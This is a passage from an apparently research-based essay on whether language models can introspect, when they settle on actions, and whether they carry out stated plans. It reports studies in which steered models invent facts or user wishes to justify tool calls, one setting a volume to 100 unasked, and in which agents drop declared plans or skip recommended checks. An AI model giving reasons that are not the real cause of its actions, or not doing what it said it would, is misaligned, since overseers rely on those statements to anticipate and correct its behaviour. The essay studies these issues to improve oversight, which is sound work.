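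### Self-prediction without training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found signs of privileged access in models without any special training. They used four tasks:

1. The model predicts a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its coming response.
2. It predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it will choose after reasoning.
3. It works out which of five similar questions produced an answer it gave.
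4. It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

Models generally answered questions about themselves better than other models answered the same questions. If there were no real advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The clue task was less useful than the others because nearly every model scored above 90 per cent on it. Only the word and dilemma tasks involve predicting behaviour.

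For the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, in separate conditions, to choose after reasoning, to choose immediately, or to predict immediately what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. The researchers conclude that the model had access to where its reasoning would lead before writing any of it out.

A less impressive explanation is that asking for a prediction may simply have led the model to read the dilemma more carefully. In tests on a different model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction made it draw on the text of the dilemma more evenly than asking for a choice did. A person asked "What will you think after you've slept on it?" may also give a more balanced answer without foreseeing anything.

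The comparison with other models has the same weakness as Binder's, since a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. It would also help to know how well the models would do if asked about AI assistants in general, an approach that worked well for Blandfort and Pawar.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested more directly whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states, by changing those states. His method, called concept injection, works as follows:

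1. Record the model's internal activity just before it responds to "Tell me about dust", and subtract its average activity for other words. What remains is a pattern associated with dust.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the dust pattern to the model's activity while it reads the question and answers.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models he tested, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they had not just made it agreeable. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting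 anything and added that the ocean was calm.

In another experiment, Lindsey tested a model's reports of its own intentions. He asked it to name the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. When he had also injected the model's internal pattern for "bread" before the reply, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation. Injecting the pattern after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's report depended partly on its earlier internal activity. Even so, the model was defending a choice it had not made, much like the people in the choice blindness experiments.

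These experiments concern a model's present and past states, so they do not show that it can forecast what it will do. But to forecast by introspection, a model needs some access to its own states, and Claude had such access only occasionally.

### What should count as introspection?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that a model must not be able to pass the test by using clues in the text it receives. The second is that the model's report must come from a representation *of* an internal state, such as "my normal state has been altered", and not just from the state itself. The paper describes a hypothetical program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activity passes a threshold. This program could be very reliable, but it would not meet the second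 condition, because it would react to its internal state without representing it.

Singh and colleagues found that some tests fail even the first condition. In one such test, Li Ji-An and colleagues had models predict labels calculated from the models' own internal activity as they read short descriptions of right and wrong acts. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could predict some of these labels as well as the models did, using only the words of the descriptions. When they changed the test to break the link between the labels and the meaning of the descriptions, the models' accuracy fell nearly to the level of always guessing the more common label.

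Concept injection meets the first condition, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. But Singh and colleagues suspected that models were only noticing that something was unusual. They added trials in which they used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept and left its internal activity alone. Lindsey's basic result had held in both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, but these models often reported an injected thought on the new trials too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

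This is a good reason to doubt what those models detect, but it is weaker evidence about Claude, because outside researchers can't alter Claude's internal activity. Claude also named the injected concept in its successful trials, which a vague sense that something was odd would not explain. However, injecting "dust" makes a model more likely to write "dust", so a sense of oddness followed by that tendency might produce the same answer. Lindsey accepts that he has not directly shown that the model represents its own states.

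*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more practical standard. It responds to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who count a report as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Song and colleagues object that this definition is too easy to meet. If someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she can correctly report a fever without introspecting.

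Their experiment tested whether models could judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four models each wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or fictional creatures called murlocs, and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it, and no better than chance.

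Under Song and colleagues' definition, a model introspects only if it can learn about itself more reliably than an outsider could by any method using the same amount of computation or less. It is unclear whether Binder's result, which they cite as evidence of privileged access, meets this standard. An outsider can find out the second character of a response by giving the model the prompt and reading what it writes. This takes about as much computation as asking the model for a prediction, and is far more accurate than 48.5 per cent.

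The standard is easier to meet when the question is about a tendency. An outsider may have to run a model hundreds of times to find out how often it lies under pressure, so even a moderately accurate answer from the model itself would save a lot of work. But on such questions, Blandfort and Pawar found almost nothing specific to the model.

### One answer and many

Binder's results and theirs may both be right, because knowing what answer one is about to give is different from knowing one's general tendency. Someone can work out 17 times 24 without knowing what share of such problems she gets wrong. To find that out, she would have to do many of them and count her mistakes.

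The best evidence for this comes from *Strangers to Themselves*, in which Blandfort and Pawar gave four models the kind of training Binder had used. Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of single answers rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models also improved on single answers, but their general self-reports improved little or not at all.

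They suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about its coming answer, so training only has to connect that information to the report. A rate across hundreds of prompts may not be in that activity. The rate follows from the model's policy, but the model would have to carry out the policy many times to discover it. This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why models that saw the exact test questions did no better than when the question was about AI agents in general. With the test questions in front of them, they could in principle have simulated their answer to each one. Perhaps untrained models don't simulate themselves unless something prompts them to, which would fit the poor results of Binder's models before training.

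Several experiments could help to settle this:

- Compare a model's self-predictions with those of a near-identical model. If the near-twin does equally well, similarity is enough to explain the advantage.
- Have the model write out its answer to each test question before predicting its rate. If this helps, models can simulate themselves but don't normally do it.
- Give a model all the questions at once and ask for an overall rate, then compare this with the average of its predictions for each question. If the average is better, the difficulty lies in combining many answers.
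- Train a probe to predict a model's rates from its internal activity as it answers. This would show whether the information is absent or the model just fails to report it.

None of these would show that a model represents its own states in Singh and colleagues' strong sense, which would also require finding a separate process inside the model that tracks those states. Developers who only want a reliable forecast don't need this evidence. If the probe finds the rates, they may be able to train the model to report them. If it doesn't, the model is in the same position as the runner's friend, and someone will have to record how often it does each thing.

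## When does a language model settle on an action, and does it carry out the plan it states?

A language model that writes a chain of thought might settle on an action while it reasons, or its internal activity might already favour one action when it starts writing. In the second case, the reasoning might do little more than justify that action. Researchers have used probes to predict single choices, sometimes before the model has written any reasoning. Libet's and Soon's experiments raised a similar question about people pressing buttons, but with a language model, researchers can record all of the activity, alter it and run the same case again.

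### Reading a choice before the reasoning starts

At each word, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model will take a certain action. Researchers fit the weights using cases where they know what the model went on to do.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Therefore I am. I Think* on two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models could answer each request directly or call a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather. The researchers gave the probe the model's activity from just before the first word of reasoning.

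They scored the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the model called a tool than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They tested each model on two public sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. The probes scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three.

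A good forecast doesn't show that the early activity affects the choice. To test this, the researchers used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, as concept injection does. They averaged the activity that came before tool calls and subtracted the average from the other cases. Adding a multiple of this difference pushed a model towards calling a tool, and subtracting it pushed the model away. They tried each push on 100 new cases, with these results at the strongest setting:

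| Model and requests | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A pattern of similar strength from an unrelated task changed none of the choices.

In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers pushed it towards a tool call, it reasoned that the volume tool must be what the user wanted, and set the volume to 100.

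Two other language models compared the reasoning with and without steering. For Qwen on When2Call, they agreed on 58 of the induced tool calls. In 53 of these, Qwen's reasoning supported the call with an invented fact or an invented user wish, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. As in the choice blindness experiments, the stated reasons were not the real cause of the choice. When steering prevented a tool call, the reasoning more often included hedging or wavering. Asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen reasoned at length about whether it also needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more information.

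These results don't show that the activity before the first word settled the choice, because the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote. Steering also worked better when the model reasoned first. At the strongest setting on When2Call, it induced tool calls in 62 per cent of Qwen's cases with reasoning and 29 per cent without. Switching off the reasoning should have made little difference if the reasoning didn't affect the choice, so steering probably worked partly by shaping the reasoning, which then led to the tool call.

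### A decision, or a clue in the prompt?

A probe can also forecast a choice that the model has not yet made. Some When2Call requests came with no tools, so anyone reading the prompt could predict that the model wouldn't call one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, although the model needs no plan to produce them.

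One way to check is to compare the probe with a program that sees only the prompt's text. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, which followed a group conversation and had to decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It might speak up because the group had accepted a wrong deadline. Before the model reasoned, the probe had an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for the text-only program, a difference well within the margin of error. After the model reasoned, the probe reached 0.976.

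Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning. A probe predicted this version's decision from its internal activity at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. So a probe can find an early decision in this task when there is one. The comparison with the original model is imperfect because the extra training did more than remove the reasoning.

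The late probe on the reasoning model has a weakness too, because by the end the model's activity reflects everything it has written, which may include the answer. But Mendi and Bent have other evidence that the reasoning matters. Without reasoning, the original model spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2 per cent with reasoning. Some of this difference comes from having any reasoning, regardless of its content. When the researchers replaced part of the reasoning with meaningless filler, many decisions changed. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so its content had a modest effect of its own.

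The two studies may both be right about their own tasks. A model can often determine from the request whether any tool fits it, but deciding whether to interrupt a conversation may take more reasoning. A model may also have an early leaning, which is more than a clue to its eventual choice but less than a finished decision, because reasoning can still overturn it.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found signs of such a leaning with one question, in which a user who wants a clean car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The user should drive because the car has to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 answers and driving in only 10. Jo gave some of Qwen3-8B's internal activity to a second language model, trained to answer questions about such activity, and asked which answer was coming. Using activity from just before the recommendation,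 the second model predicted "walk" for 15 of 22 answers, including five of the six that went on to recommend driving. On unrelated text, it predicted "walk" only 17 per cent of the time.

Nine of the ten correct answers came when the model had reasoned first, so reasoning may occasionally have overturned a leaning towards walking. This evidence is weak because it comes from one question and a few answers. The method is also sensitive to wording. In a check where the text already contained the answer, the second model named it in 11 of 16 cases when Jo asked it to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked an open question.

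### Settling during the reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked which move a model favored throughout its reasoning. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. Before each move it reasoned, then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, made the model choose immediately, and recorded the probability of each move.

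Over 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move that the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Guessing among four moves would give 0.25, so the model favored that move only slightly at the start. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

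The rise was nearly the same when the researchers counted only points before the model had proposed a move in its reasoning, so the model wasn't just repeating what it had written. When the model did state a choice, its preference had almost always settled earlier, typically about 520 tokens (words or parts of words) before. Someone following the reasoning as it was written would therefore learn of the choice late, and much of what she read after the halfway point would make no difference to the move.

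But nobody could have identified the halfway point at the time, because Okcu and colleagues define it as the point after which the preferred move never changed again, and the model had already dropped several earlier preferences. A move a model makes when someone cuts it off is also closer to a leaning than a decision. If the runner's friend woke her at five and demanded an answer, she might say "I'll stay in bed" and still be undecided.

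Few of the changes in the preferred move happened because the model had corrected a mistake about the maze. The researchers separately asked it about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left, and compared its answers before and after 682 changes of preference. Any answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 cases. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and then tried to move that way.

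Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues combined the description of one position with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had made from the described position.

Adding one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct always changed its preference when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and still did so in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6 per cent of cases.

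Steering, by contrast, produced the intended move only 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random pattern of the same strength did. This seems to conflict with the results on tool calls, but the studies used different models and tasks, and Okcu and colleagues steered only the last dozen tokens before the forced choice, whereas Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the reasoning. Both results fit the view that a model's reasoning usually helps produce its choice, even when an early leaning has influenced that reasoning.

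### Planning a few words ahead

A model that writes one word at a time may also need to settle on a later word in advance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", it should write "an" first. Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning only if the model has an internal representation of the later word that both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it so that it fits.

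They tested Qwen models of several sizes. The largest model whose internal activity they examined, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the smallest always wrote "a". In the larger models, they found activity patterns that represented "accountant" before the models chose between "a" and "an". Switching these patterns off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped the models that had got it wrong. The models were therefore planning, but only one word ahead.

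To test planning over a longer span, the researchers gave the models the first line of a couplet to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers then weakened the pattern for the original rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened the pattern for a different one. The model now produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so it was carrying the sound forward. But the rest of the new line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did. The model seems to have started the line without having chosen its final word, and to have chosen a rhyming word only near the end.

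There were a few signs of slightly longer plans, such as a pattern for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Earlier work at Anthropic had found that after a line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared the word "rabbit" and wrote the next line to lead up to it. Planning improved with size in the Qwen models, so their short plans are weak evidence of how far ahead the largest current models can plan.

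### From a stated decision to the next act

A model that can't hold a long plan in its internal activity can still write one down and consult it. Checking whether it does what it wrote is easiest when it acts immediately afterward. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker. In one condition, the models reasoned, stated a decision such as "call" or "raise", and then entered their move.

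The models almost always made the move they had explicitly stated as their decision. When Wang compared the move with the line stating that decision, the two differed in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An earlier check had used a program that searched the models' reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the decision. Among the decisions the program could read, it found mismatches of 26.4 per cent for Claude and 22.0 per cent for Gemini. These figures were higher because players often mention moves they go on to reject, and the program frequently picked one of those.

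The stated decisions followed less reliably from the reasoning. In a separate test, Claude had to write down its chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, and a rule for using them. In one hand it put its chance of winning at 42 per cent and the break-even point at 16.7 per cent. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning was more than five points above the break-even point, but it decided to call because its hand had "marginal strength". It then called, as it had decided.

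Claude misapplied its own rule in this way 218 times, and in 99.5 per cent of these cases it decided more cautiously than the rule required. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically reduced these mistakes from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. Another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, made them much less often. Claude's stated decision is therefore a better guide to its next move at the table than a prediction worked out from its reasoning.

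### Commitments over ten turns

Researchers call a language model an agent when it works through many steps with tools. In *CivBench* (2026), Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues had agents play Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns. In a diary, the agents had to list concrete actions for the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. The researchers then looked at what the agents did.

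An agent earned full credit for a commitment it carried out within ten turns and half credit for one it partly carried out. The three models with enough data scored between 48.2 and 65.8 per cent. These scores come from 142 commitments in 13 of the 23 games, which is too little data to rank the models. Because of the half credit, the scores also aren't equivalent to the rates at which people carry out their intentions. An agent could score 58 per cent by completing 58 per cent of its commitments and ignoring the rest, or by completing 40 per cent and partly completing another 36 per cent.

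Some agents may only have been slow to carry out their commitments. Across all commitments, the score was 40.8 per cent after five turns, 57.7 per cent after ten and 63.4 per cent after twenty. But most of what the agents had left undone after ten turns was still undone after twenty.

The score doesn't distinguish neglect from a sensible change of plan. An agent that meant to found a city, for example, may find an enemy army on the site and rightly give up the plan. But changed circumstances can hardly explain another unkept commitment, which was to check how close each player was to winning. Checking takes a single request to the game, and the agents' instructions recommended it every 20 turns, but the agents did it only every 30 to 75. In 20 of the defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of these the agent never checked during those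 turns. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that checking would have saved the games.

The diary is also an artificial source of plans, because the agents were instructed to write down commitments. They might be better or worse at keeping plans they made unprompted.

### Plans with many steps

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carry out whole plans. Three models each wrote a plan for a task, then acted one step at a time with the plan still visible to them. The tasks included using websites, repairing software and doing chores in a simulated house. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every declared step in order, allowing other actions in between.

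The share of runs that passed ranged from 12.1 per cent, for Google's Gemma repairing software, to 67.9 per cent, for DeepSeek on one set of website tasks. Agents kept to longer plans less often. In the simulated house, they kept to 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, depending on the model, 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

Some decline is inevitable as plans grow longer if one missed step counts as a failure. An agent that carried out each step 85 per cent of the time would complete 44 per cent of five-step plans and 20 per cent of ten-step plans. The drop in the simulated house was steeper than this, so the agents there seem to have become less likely to carry out each step in longer plans.

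The exact percentages are uncertain, because no program can precisely measure whether an agent followed its plan when people disagree about it. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with them was about as weak.

Writing a plan down also improved results only slightly. In the simulated house, DeepSeek completed 44 per cent of tasks without a declared plan and 48 per cent with one. It completed 84 per cent when separate software divided the task into subgoals and supplied them in order. Another method reached 92 per cent, but it tried several plans and kept the best result. The gains were smaller for software repair, where DeepSeek's success rose from 36 per cent with a plan in its prompt to 44 per cent with the subgoal method. The subgoal software works roughly as an if-then plan does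 for a person, by bringing up the next step when it is time to do it.

### How distance affects reliability

The models in the poker study almost always did what they had just said they would do, while agents in the longer tasks often dropped plans they had written many steps earlier. This suggests that stated plans become less reliable the further ahead the action is. But the studies used different models and tasks, and they scored partial follow-through differently. A plan fails Oota's test if one step is missing, while CivBench gives half credit for a half-finished commitment, so we can't tell from these results how quickly reliability falls.

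They also don't separate two effects of distance. The further ahead an agent announces an action, the more chances it has to lose track of its plan or to learn something that makes the plan a bad one. Researchers could tell these effects apart by having the same agent announce the same action one, ten and fifty steps ahead, in some games where nothing unexpected happens and others where something does. If the agent still dropped its plans in the uneventful games, new information couldn't be the reason.

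Anyone who relies on an agent can ask it to state its next action just before any step it can't undo, and have software compare the statement with the act. In the poker study, such statements were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. But a statement made so late leaves little time to prepare or object. A person who needs a day's notice has to rely on the earlier plan, and should ask again as the time approaches.
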